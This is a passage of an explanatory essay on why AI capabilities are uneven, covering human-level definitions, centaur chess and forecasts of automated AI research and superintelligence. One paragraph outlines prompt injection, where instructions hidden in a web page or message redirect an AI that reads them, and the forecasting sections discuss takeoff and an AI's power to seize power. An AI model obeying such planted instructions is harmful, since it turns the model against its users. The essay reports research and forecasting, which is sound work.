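One reason for this unevenness is that a lot of work depends on context that nobody can paste into a prompt. Toner contrasts a codebase, which is already text, with the job of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown. The colleague has to use several awkward university portals, recognize which guidance documents are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to call or email them. An AI with accounts on the portals, access to the office's mail and a durable memory could pick up much of this. Training ahead of time would help less, since Toner expects that a system built for Georgetown's finances would have to be rebuilt for the next employer. The remaining context is knowledge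 that people have never written down, which a newcomer can get only by doing the job for a while.

AI can also be unreliable at a task because someone is trying to make it fail. A team of scientists can use AI in private, without adversaries. But a customer-service agent on the open web may face hackers, and a military system has an enemy with every reason to trick it. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the AI will read. More training makes known tricks less effective, and developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do. But attackers adapt to each defense, so even a model that was equally skilled at every task could still be reliable in one workplace and unsafe in another.

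Physical work needs better machines as well as better models. Some materials research already suits robots, which can mix powders or liquids and measure the product automatically. Toner's husband, a chemist, does research that doesn't suit them. He builds a part, finds out why it doesn't quite work and builds another. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could give him the advice that an experienced colleague gives by video. An AI could get some of that practice in simulation, but only to the extent that the simulator gets the physics right. People also struggle when they can't handle the equipment themselves. A reader who taught an electronics lab over Zoom during the pandemic found it nearly impossible.

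Finally, some work depends on relationships that take months or years to build. AI is already good at one-to-one conversation in text. Toner thinks it will be much longer before an AI can run a video call full of people with conflicting goals as well as an experienced executive can, or build a vendor's trust over several years. Better video and memory should help with the meeting. Building trust is harder to train for because the reward arrives so late, and some of that trust may depend on whether the vendor would rather deal with a person.

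### Stored skill and learning on the spot

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has a more general explanation for the uneven results. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill someone has stored up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. Greenblatt thinks current models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence and much less fluid intelligence. They make up for the shortfall with very broad knowledge and good rules of thumb for each field.

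People don't have time to memorize everything, so someone who knows a lot has usually learned quickly. A model can train for far longer and retain far more, so its knowledge is poor evidence of how fast it learns. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives the example of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The essay's author once thought a human-level score would mean general AI had arrived, but models came to do very well on the exam while remaining mediocre at much else. The essay adds that the two kinds of intelligence, knowledge and the ability to learn, lie on a continuum, and that models do more than repeat their training data.

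Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, offered Greenblatt a simpler explanation based on how models are trained. A model predicts the next token some ten trillion times, then does perhaps ten million short exercises. People then ask it to rebuild a video game or do original research, which takes days of learning and adapting that it has never practiced. Greenblatt partly agreed. He thought that people who had only ever done eight-hour school projects would struggle with a year-long one at first, but would probably work out how to do it. Kokotajlo, who used to teach philosophy, was less sure, because he had seen students who had written only three-paragraph essays struggle with long ones. But he accepted that people need only a few examples, while models need many more.

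The two positions ended up fairly close, but they emphasize different remedies. If the main problem is a lack of practice, developers can add longer and more varied exercises. If models instead learn too little from each example, every new kind of work will need its own large supply of exercises until someone improves how models learn.

Other participants disagreed about what reinforcement learning contributes. One held that it produces something like fluid intelligence that works only on topics close to the training exercises, and that elsewhere a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Another thought that pretraining supplies most of the intelligence and that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model reliable, which matters most for long tasks. If every step of a task has to succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of finishing a five-step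 task from 77% to 95%, and a fifty-step task from 8% to 61%. A model could therefore look much better at long projects without learning any faster.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers learning on the job the most important missing ability. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives written notes to the next, who has to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. He argued that users can teach a model only in this way, because it keeps at most a summary of the session. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that companies were paying for training exercises in skills as specific as using Excel for financial models, which would be pointless if AI were about to learn such skills by itself.

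Greenblatt replied to the first essay that the difference is one of degree. People notice when something went well and adjust, and in principle reinforcement learning can do the same. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both. Kokotajlo expects a gradual transition in which developers retrain models on recent work weekly and later daily.

### Very large tasks that are cheap to check

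In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt considered software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He estimated that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on these tasks. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, where he had expected a factor of four. The tasks that AI could complete 90% of the time were much shorter.

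Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write a set of tests, change the program, run the tests and repair whatever failed, repeating this for as long as the budget lasts. A bad decision usually shows up as a failed test, so it rarely ruins the project. Easy checking therefore helps both during training and while the model works. Greenblatt thinks AI does far better on tasks it can check itself than on tasks only its developers can check, and that the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller. If he is right, reinforcement learning accounts for only part of AI's advantage in software, and a model could improve at other work without more training if someone gave it a good way to check its progress.

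He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of his written guidance, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result rivaled a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. He also gave the AI the research task of improving something that experts had already optimized well. It made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding ideas and choosing among them. In his safety research, the largest obstacle was that the AI judged work to be good when it wasn't. These are one person's estimates, and he did not identify the projects, but the contrast between the software and research results is large.

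The condition that a task must need few new ideas has become less strict since then. In October, an AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture using a new construction, and a computer could check that proof too. Easy checking now looks like the more important of Greenblatt's two conditions, at least in mathematics.

A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* objected that these tasks are also unusually easy to split up. An unlimited supply of programmers, each working for only a few days, could eventually copy an existing program. Each could choose a failing test, look at how the original behaves, fix that one thing and make sure that nothing else broke. The resulting code would be messy, with many mistakes wherever there was no test, which is roughly what AI produces. If the horizon is measured by how long each worker must stay, a project that takes one person a year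 might have a horizon of only a few days or a week.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had made a similar point in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. A 100-question arithmetic test is 100 separate 30-second tasks, and many large software projects may consist of many pieces that each take a few weeks. A mathematician's year-long work on one conjecture may not divide this way. Cotra doubts that splitting will always work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

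Greenblatt broadly agreed with the objection and accepted that the horizon might be only a few days by this definition. He replied that a few days may be enough to matter a great deal when thousands of copies can work at once, and that AI is already very good at picking up a project from clear notes. The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt what AI can do in software, but it does mean his evidence is a poor guide to work that someone has to hold in mind as a whole.

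Tests can also make a result look better than it is. Greenblatt's examples included a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude had written almost entirely by itself. Another commenter, citing a published comparison, complained that the compiler covered only the easier parts of the job and was over 100,000 times slower than an ordinary one. A test that checks only whether the output is correct would not catch that.

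### Will the gaps fill?

These explanations support two different predictions. The first is that broader training will fill the gaps, as developers find ways to reward more kinds of work and the skills AI learns there spread to other tasks. The second is that the same advances will also carry AI further ahead on tasks where results are easy to check, so new gaps will open as fast as old ones close.

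Some work that seems uncheckable today may only seem so because models still do it too badly. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives some support to this explanation. It had 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, reproduce the same AI safety experiment, and scored each attempt on 14 requirements. On a pass-or-fail basis, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so bad that a grader could hardly have told them apart, so in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to train for. This is a single task with a checkable result, however, so it shows less about taste or long-term strategy.

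Some training methods aren't limited to human-level performance, which supports the second prediction. Toner notes that pretraining tends toward human level because it imitates people, whereas AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, went far past the best human players. Abilities also improve at different speeds. Greenblatt thinks that taste and judgment in fields without much reinforcement learning improve mainly through pretraining, where progress may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. Suppose one ability doubles every four months and another every ten. After two years, the first will have grown 64-fold and the second about fivefold, a gain the first made more than 14 months earlier.

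Both predictions therefore imply that today's weak spots will improve, so a better score on a known weakness can't show which is right. If wider training fills the gaps, AI should also get better at tasks that nobody trained it for, and its worst skills should trail its best by fewer months each year. If new peaks keep forming, each weakness should persist until someone builds exercises for it, and the lag in skills without such exercises should hold steady or grow. An index like that of Morris and colleagues could help show which is happening, if it had no upper limit.

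"Hard to check" also covers several kinds of task, as *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* points out, and AI may not get good at them all at the same time. One commenter there expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the others. Toner's own guess in 2025 lay between the two predictions. She expected automatic grading to reach a few more fields, which make up a small share of what people want from AI. She also expected skills to transfer well enough that a few hundred or a few thousand chosen examples would be enough for many other fields. She did not know whether one set of examples would cover a job as broad as running an online business, or whether booking a flight and scheduling a meeting would each need its own set.

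AI's recent progress in using computers fits the first prediction, and its progress in mathematics fits the second. It is still unclear how quickly AI improves at ordinary work that developers haven't targeted. Someone could find out by choosing fifty such tasks now, keeping them private and testing each new model on them.

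## When uneven AI counts as human-level, and how far off superintelligence then is

Deciding whether an AI is human-level requires a rule that turns its skill profile into a yes or a no, even when the profile is complete. For an uneven AI, the choice of rule can shift the date when it counts as human-level by years.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is to take the average. Hendrycks and colleagues average an AI's scores on their ten abilities and count it as human-level at 100%. Below that, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. But no score can exceed full marks, so an AI can average 100% only by getting full marks in all ten.

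Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the leniency. A high average can hide a complete failure at something essential, so Fourati treats the average as one member of a family of rules that penalize weak skills more and more heavily. For *n* scores sᵢ:

M(p) = [ (1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

This is the ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest single score as p keeps falling. Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean.

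The 16% is partly an artifact of how Fourati handled a zero. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories, which would have made its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given a geometric mean of about 39%. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would be above 50%.

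Under the weakest-skill rule, an AI is human-level only if none of its skills falls below the human standard. People would also fail this test if the standard were a specialist's. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* points out that if the term means being the best at everything, no human has human-level intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing AI with one well-educated adult rather than with the combined knowledge of all such adults. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are general and argue that AI should specialize.

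A rule based on whole jobs counts a weak skill only if the job uses it. This is probably closest to what an employer wants to know, but it requires good descriptions of the jobs. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argues that nobody in AI has provided them, and that tests measure whatever is easy to measure. It opens with a remark by the AI researcher Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, which has since been solved, before it could reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston.

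A definition of human-level AI based on jobs also has to specify a price. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguishes between a machine that can do what people do at any cost and one that can do it for what a person costs, which might arrive years later. An AI accountant that cost $10,000 an hour would pass a test of skill without putting any accountants out of work. If its cost fell fourfold each year, it would cost about $39 an hour after four years.

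The fourth rule tests whether an AI has the skills to produce one particular effect, such as automating AI research, replacing most office workers or seizing power, rather than how it compares with people in general. An AI's weakness at a skill is reassuring to someone worried about one of these effects only if the effect requires that skill. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a threshold of this kind, the arrival of AI agents with superhuman strategic ability, and argues that it matters far more than the thresholds people usually watch.

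It is hard to know in advance which skills an AI needs to have a given effect, because it may do the work differently from people. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters very likely had a poorer feel for a position than their opponents, but they won because they could search through many more moves. Go programs that beat the world's best players had a weakness that even intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. An AI with mediocre taste in research could perhaps make up for it by trying every promising idea at once.

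### An example with three skills

Suppose an AI has only three skills. It is at 4 times expert level in mathematics, at expert level in writing, and at 0.25 times expert level in managing long projects. All three double every year. Under the weakest-skill rule, the AI becomes human-level in two years, when its skills are 16, 4 and 1 times expert level.

Suppose also that superintelligence requires every skill to be at least 8 times expert level. The AI will reach that point five years from now, however we define "human-level". The definition only changes the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

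Suppose there are three equally common jobs. One needs only mathematics, another needs mathematics and writing, and the third needs all three skills. Under the jobs rule, the AI counts as human-level when it can do most of these jobs, which means two.

| Rule for human level | When the AI meets it | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| An effect that needs only mathematics | 2 years ago | 7 years |
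| Ordinary average of the three skills | About 10 months ago | 5.8 years |
| Most jobs | Today | 5 years |
| Weakest skill | In 2 years | 3 years |

Two forecasters could agree on how good AI will be at every skill on every date and still disagree about whether superintelligence comes three or seven years after human-level AI, because they define those terms differently. Real skills are hard to compare numerically, since nobody knows what it would mean to be four times as good as an expert at running a meeting, but the ambiguity in these definitions affects real forecasts too.

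### Late to human level, close to superintelligence

Under the weakest-skill rule, an uneven AI reaches human level late, when its other skills are already far ahead of people's. Grace noted in 2015 that an AI with the full set of human skills would be what people usually think of as extremely superhuman. Even at that time, any such AI would have been much better than people at arithmetic.

Greenblatt makes a similar prediction about fluid intelligence. He expects AIs to be extremely superhuman in most fields by the time they fully match people in fluid intelligence, because they can train for much longer and have other advantages. He also expects AI to automate most kinds of research before then. He thinks AI will surpass people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after it fully automates AI research.

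Yudkowsky and Nate Soares usually avoid the term "human-level" because it could reasonably mean several things. They prefer to talk about AI that clearly surpasses people. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their book on the dangers of superintelligence, they note that there was no exact day when computers started playing human-level chess.

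How much unevenness shortens the final step depends on the rule for superintelligence. A perfectly even AI with all three skills at expert level today is human-level now. If its skills also double every year, they all reach 8 times expert level in three years. The uneven AI in the example takes two years to become human-level and another three to become superintelligent. Unevenness therefore delays both milestones by two years but doesn't shorten the step between them.

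The step from human level to superintelligence is shorter if the rule for superintelligence is more lenient than the rule for human level. If an average of 8 is enough, the uneven AI becomes superintelligent in about 2.2 years, ten weeks after its weakest skill reaches expert level. The common definition of superintelligence is lenient, since the phrase "virtually all" cognitive tasks allows a few exceptions. An AI with a hundred skills, one of them very poor, could become superintelligent before it was fully human-level.

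By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares's definitions lengthen the gap, because their standard for superhuman AI is lenient and their standard for superintelligence is strict. They call an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and finding out what is true, even if top humans still beat it at a few tasks. They call it superintelligent only if people, even in groups, cannot compete with it in any practically important domain. The length of the gap matters less to their argument because they think AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent.

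The step could also be short if an AI's strong skills help improve its weak ones, as might happen if AI took over AI research. But weak skills may hold that research back. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought rapid acceleration would become more likely as models became less "spiky", because a more even AI could improve itself in every way it needed to, while a spiky one might get stuck where it was incompetent.

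### When the last skill is slow

The example gives all three skills the same growth rate, but a skill may be the last to reach human level because it improves slowly. If the AI's project management ability doubles only once every four years, it takes eight years to reach expert level, by which time the AI is at 1,024 times expert level in mathematics. Project management then takes another twelve years to reach 8 times expert level. By the time AI reached full human level, it would already have changed the world enormously, and superintelligence by the strict rule would still be more than a decade away.

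Whether the strict rule is right depends on what the lagging skill is for. An AI that was superhuman at everything except reading analog clocks would be superintelligent for any practical purpose. But if an AI drafted brilliant legal arguments and was only as good as an average lawyer at judging whether a jury would believe a witness, it would keep losing cases that depended on a witness. Even better arguments wouldn't help much. Some weaknesses limit nearly everything an AI can accomplish, and poor judgment about which projects are worth doing could be one of them.

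AI might also need the last missing skill in order to acquire it. A critic asked Greenblatt how AIs with little fluid intelligence could do the research that would give them more. He replied that the research might not require very much. He expects the AIs of that time to have about as much fluid intelligence, over a few months of work, as somewhat weaker human engineers and scientists. Large numbers of these AIs, better than top researchers in other ways, would then probably close the gap. Greenblatt could see why this looked circular but didn't think it was. His answer works if AI research is mostly a matter of trying many fairly obvious ideas, as one participant in the discussion described it. If the missing ability depends on a rare insight, large numbers of AIs without that ability might not help much.

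### A new kind of AI

The argument so far assumes that superintelligence will develop from AI with a profile like today's. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubts this. In 2025 he predicted that large language models would never become superintelligent and that someone would instead discover a learning algorithm more like the brain's. He thought that once AI built on such an algorithm did anything impressive, superintelligence might take only zero to 30 more person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the figure for the same gap at millions of person-years.

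Byrnes notes that one brain design, little changed since people's ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, was enough for farming, computers and rockets. Evolution can't have prepared people for each of these separately, so he concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. He thinks language models lack this core and get most of their power from imitating human text, so they become useful quickly but then have trouble going beyond what people know.

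A brain-like AI would have no such shortcut and would have to build its understanding from scratch. Most of the difficult research would therefore come before the AI looked impressive. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a brain-like AI to human level. He thinks the AI might go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, possibly within a single training run.

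If he is right, the jaggedness of current models is weak evidence of how superintelligence will arrive. The new AI would learn whatever a job required, as a new employee does but much faster, so its developers wouldn't need to add missing skills one at a time.

Greenblatt replied that weaker versions of the new method should come first, and that developers would probably combine them with language models, so progress would be smoother than Byrnes expects. He also doubted that a simple idea is always quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of how modern language models work, yet it took years of research to make them as good as they are. The first brain-like systems might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to match top experts. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train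 a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

He also read the AlphaZero comparison differently. He estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play would require 30 to 300 times as much computing, if developers adapted the system properly to each scale. If the computing used for training grew fourfold a year, that increase would take about two and a half to four years.

Another participant argued that partial copies of the brain's algorithm should be useful, since evolution builds things out of small improvements that each help on their own. Someone else replied that inventors also developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that worked, but a person who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

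Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, in the same category as search engines, but in 2026 they proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. This counts against part of his view, but it doesn't rule out a much better algorithm that nobody has found yet. Byrnes said that if language models found that algorithm, it might hardly matter to his argument. His main prediction is difficult to check in advance because it implies that the new kind of AI will look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent.

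### The record in chess

Machines can take decades to pass through the human range in a single skill. In chess they took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That period starts in 1957, when a program played at about 800 points on the Elo rating scale, roughly a beginner's level. It ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902, higher than any person's up to 2020. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The end date depends on what counts as surpassing humans. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not show that it was the stronger player overall.

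By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. On these figures, programs gained an average of 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006 and 47 points a year afterward, so passing the best humans hardly changed the pace. But chess programs don't design their successors, so they are a poor test of what would happen if AI improved AI.

Go programs also took more than 30 years to advance from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* contrasts this record with an older argument that AI would cross the human range very quickly. Its author found that argument convincing until Grace's data suggested the opposite. But these histories are a poor guide to how fast current AI improves, since it went from contest mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis in less than a year.

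People stayed useful in chess for some time after machines overtook them. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) report that centaurs consistently won, even though the programs were already superhuman. The human partner could, for example, notice where two programs gave different analyses and have them examine those positions further.

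Centaurs' lead depended on the measure used. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from those tournaments with about as many by programs playing alone. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances whose moves most often matched those of a stronger, later program. But they came out slightly behind the programs when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors.

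The advantage disappeared first in fast games. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) describes a debate in which some players thought that people no longer added anything in a 90-minute game but still did with a day for each move. People kept an edge longer in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards shows how he won a game as late as 2017 with a move that programs had missed.

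Then programs based on neural networks became widely available. Edwards won the world correspondence chess championship that ran from 2020 to 2022, but one of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who forfeited nearly every game. Of the 120 games in the final that weren't decided by that error or by forfeits, only one had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). So many draws show that players with similar programs could rarely beat one another, but they don't prove that people added nothing, since very strong play tends to produce draws anyway.

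Human partners also used to help by choosing between chess programs that gave conflicting advice. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice.

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested when a weaker partner improves a team's play at chess. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. When the partners were similar in strength, Maia alone scored 40% against a common opponent, and the pair scored 54% with a manager that had learned from the results of earlier games. With a much stronger Leela, neither that manager nor an expert chess program could make the pair better than Leela alone.

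A third manager, which could simulate how the game would continue after each move, still did better with the mismatched pairs than Leela did alone. Maia's advice was valuable in a few positions, but the other managers couldn't identify them. People may likewise remain better than a superhuman AI at some parts of a job and still be unable to improve its work, because nobody knows when to overrule it.

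## How automated AI research could leave human researchers nothing to add

The argument for a fast takeoff doesn't require AI to be human-level at everything, since an AI that could do AI research without people could work on its other weaknesses later. An AI with uneven abilities might also take over AI research early, because the work happens on computers, many of the results are easy to measure, and AI companies are trying hard to make their models good at it. Greenblatt makes this case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Developers can turn pieces of AI research into exercises with automatic scores. One exercise might have a model use eight specialized chips to train a small language model, about the size of GPT-2, to a set level of performance as fast as possible. Another might ask for a better image classifier. Greenblatt expects the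 skills models learn this way to carry over fairly well to research on the largest models.

Greenblatt thinks AI research suits this kind of training even better than mathematics does in some respects. A mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close to working, but someone who wants to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there. Improvements also tend to add up, so an AI could find many small ones and combine them. He also considers machine learning a shallow field, in which few important ideas take long to understand.

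Patel was less sure, and gave as a counterexample the discovery of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power. An AI that had only practiced lowering a score might never have thought to look for them. He also expected the easy ideas to run out by about 2030. Greenblatt replied that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly, and that the main thing AI lacks is a feel for the details of experiments.

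Patel then asked why progress hadn't already been faster if it depends so much on intelligence. Many researchers in 2022 were trying to get models to reason, yet they succeeded only once they had far more computing power. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning could have produced interesting results even with GPT-3, but only if researchers had got many small details right. Abundant computing power later made mistakes in those details matter less. This leaves open the extent to which better researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power.

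Greenblatt's median guess is that once AI roughly matches the top human experts at AI research, it will make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. About six years separate GPT-3 from Anthropic's Mythos models, and he estimates that the computing used for training grew a little over 1,000-fold between them. To repeat such a jump in a year with the same chips, an AI would have to make up for nearly all of that growth with better methods.

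### Five milestones

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns this argument into a computer simulation. The group's forecasters, who include Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, divide AI research into two skills. Coding covers everything involved in carrying out experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results, and it includes setting the overall direction of research. The simulation tracks AI's progress through five milestones:

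| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the human coders at a leading AI company, using 5% of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, with research taste that matches the company's best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the best researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
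| Superintelligence | Surpass the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The Automated Coder milestone compares AI working alone with people working alone, so a company that reached it would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. As Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the engineers could still help, but the company could manage without them.

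An AI counts as Top-Expert-Dominating if it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The simulation only roughly translates skill at AI research into skill at other work, so it is more reliable for the first three milestones than for the last two.

### How the simulation moves between them

The first stage is the automation of coding. The forecasters extend METR's trend in time horizons and guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then adjust the trend, which could slow if companies run short of chips, money, staff or energy, and speed up as AI accelerates its own development. Growth could also speed up if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The forecasters think this is likely because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon,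 which steady exponential growth never reaches.

This last adjustment is a guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this adjustment alone can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In 2026, the forecasters added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI already speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue.

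In the second stage, AI automates research taste. Once AI does all the coding, a company can set up experiments almost instantly, but it still has limited chips to run them on. Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labor would speed up research only about 15-fold in the simulation. Better taste helps more because it multiplies the value of every experiment. An AI with five times the taste learns five times as much from the same computing power, which is why *TastyBench* describes taste as a multiplier on computing efficiency. This stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when it masters coding and keeps improving fast. It can stall if AI's taste is poor and more coders would only add to the experiments waiting for chips.

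In the simulation, AI first replaces the human researchers with the worst taste, which raises the company's average taste only a little. The average rises faster as AI overtakes better researchers. Once AI matches the very best, the simulation treats every human researcher as obsolete.

Calling human researchers "obsolete" assumes that taste can be measured on a single scale, as the simulation does. This leaves out people who are worse than the AI overall but notice things it misses, as human partners once did in freestyle chess. Taste may be jagged, so that an AI could be better than anyone at predicting which change to a training run will help, but worse than some people at recognizing that a whole line of research is pointless. The few people who set a company's direction may also matter more than their share of the average suggests. If so, some human researchers, perhaps only a handful,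 would remain useful for longer than the simulation implies.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without people. Progress depends on the supply of chips and on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. If its taste improves too slowly, the intelligence explosion fades, and the company has to wait for more computing power before it can reach superintelligence.

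### The scenario in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues had already described these stages in *AI 2027* (April 2025), a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any person. Together they do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. The company's progress on algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because extra coders help less and less.

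By June, most of OpenBrain's staff have nothing useful to contribute. Some slow down their AI teams by micromanaging them, while others just watch the performance scores rise. The best researchers no longer write code, but they still help to plan the research. When they suggest an idea, the AI often replies with a report showing that it tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Even so, research would slow by 50% if all the people left.

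In September, OpenBrain has a model that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its staff can barely follow what is happening. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the superhuman coder and about four months after AI could do all of the research.

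AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divides that time by the speed-up from AI. If people needed three years and AI made research five times as fast, the step would take about seven months. Lifland considers the estimate of the time people would need the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask experts for it.

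The forecasters later found a mistake in their prediction of when the superhuman coder would arrive. They had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, but improvements get harder to find once the easiest have been made. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that does research a million times as fast as people would achieve very little if the algorithms it worked on were already nearly perfect. After correcting this and other problems, the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development less in the period before it fully automates coding. In 2026, they judged that real progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

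### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

An intelligence explosion requires research to speed up faster than ideas become harder to find. One way to express this is to ask how long it takes for the speed of research to double, and then how long the next doubling takes. The ratio between the two is *b*. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the total time needed depends on *b* as follows:

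| Doublings | Research speed | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4x | 20 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| 4 | 16x | 30 months | 48 months | 64 months |
| 10 | 1,024x | 39 months | 120 months | 312 months |

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take no more than 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If the ratio is 1.2 instead, research still gets faster, but the tenth doubling alone takes more than five years. So a modest difference in the ratio determines whether progress is explosive or steady.

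The AI Futures Model calculates *b* from two numbers. The first, β, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. To make AI software ten times as efficient, researchers must multiply the total research ever done by 10 to the power β. The second, *m*, measures how much AI's taste improves as the software becomes more efficient. A tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies taste, and therefore the speed of research, by 10 to the power *m*.

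To double the speed of research, software efficiency has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m), which requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(β/m). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β/m) times as much research as the one before, but AI now does that research twice as fast:

b = 2^(β/m) / 2 = 2^(β/m − 1)

The ratio is below 1 if *m* is greater than β, which means that taste improves faster than ideas become scarce. In the median case, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Each doubling then requires about 2.4 times as much research as the last, but the research is done twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 20% longer. With these values, better taste alone would not cause an explosion.

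The forecasters are very unsure of both inputs. In 38% of their simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% the ratio is 0.7 or lower, which makes progress about as explosive as in the calculations behind *AI 2027*. The ratio leaves out new chips and further improvements in coding. The full simulation includes them, so it can reach superintelligence fairly soon even when the ratio is above 1.

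The median result would be easy to overturn. If *m* were 27% higher, each doubling would take exactly as long as the last, and any larger increase would produce an explosion. A ratio of 0.7 would require *m* to be about 2.6 times as high.

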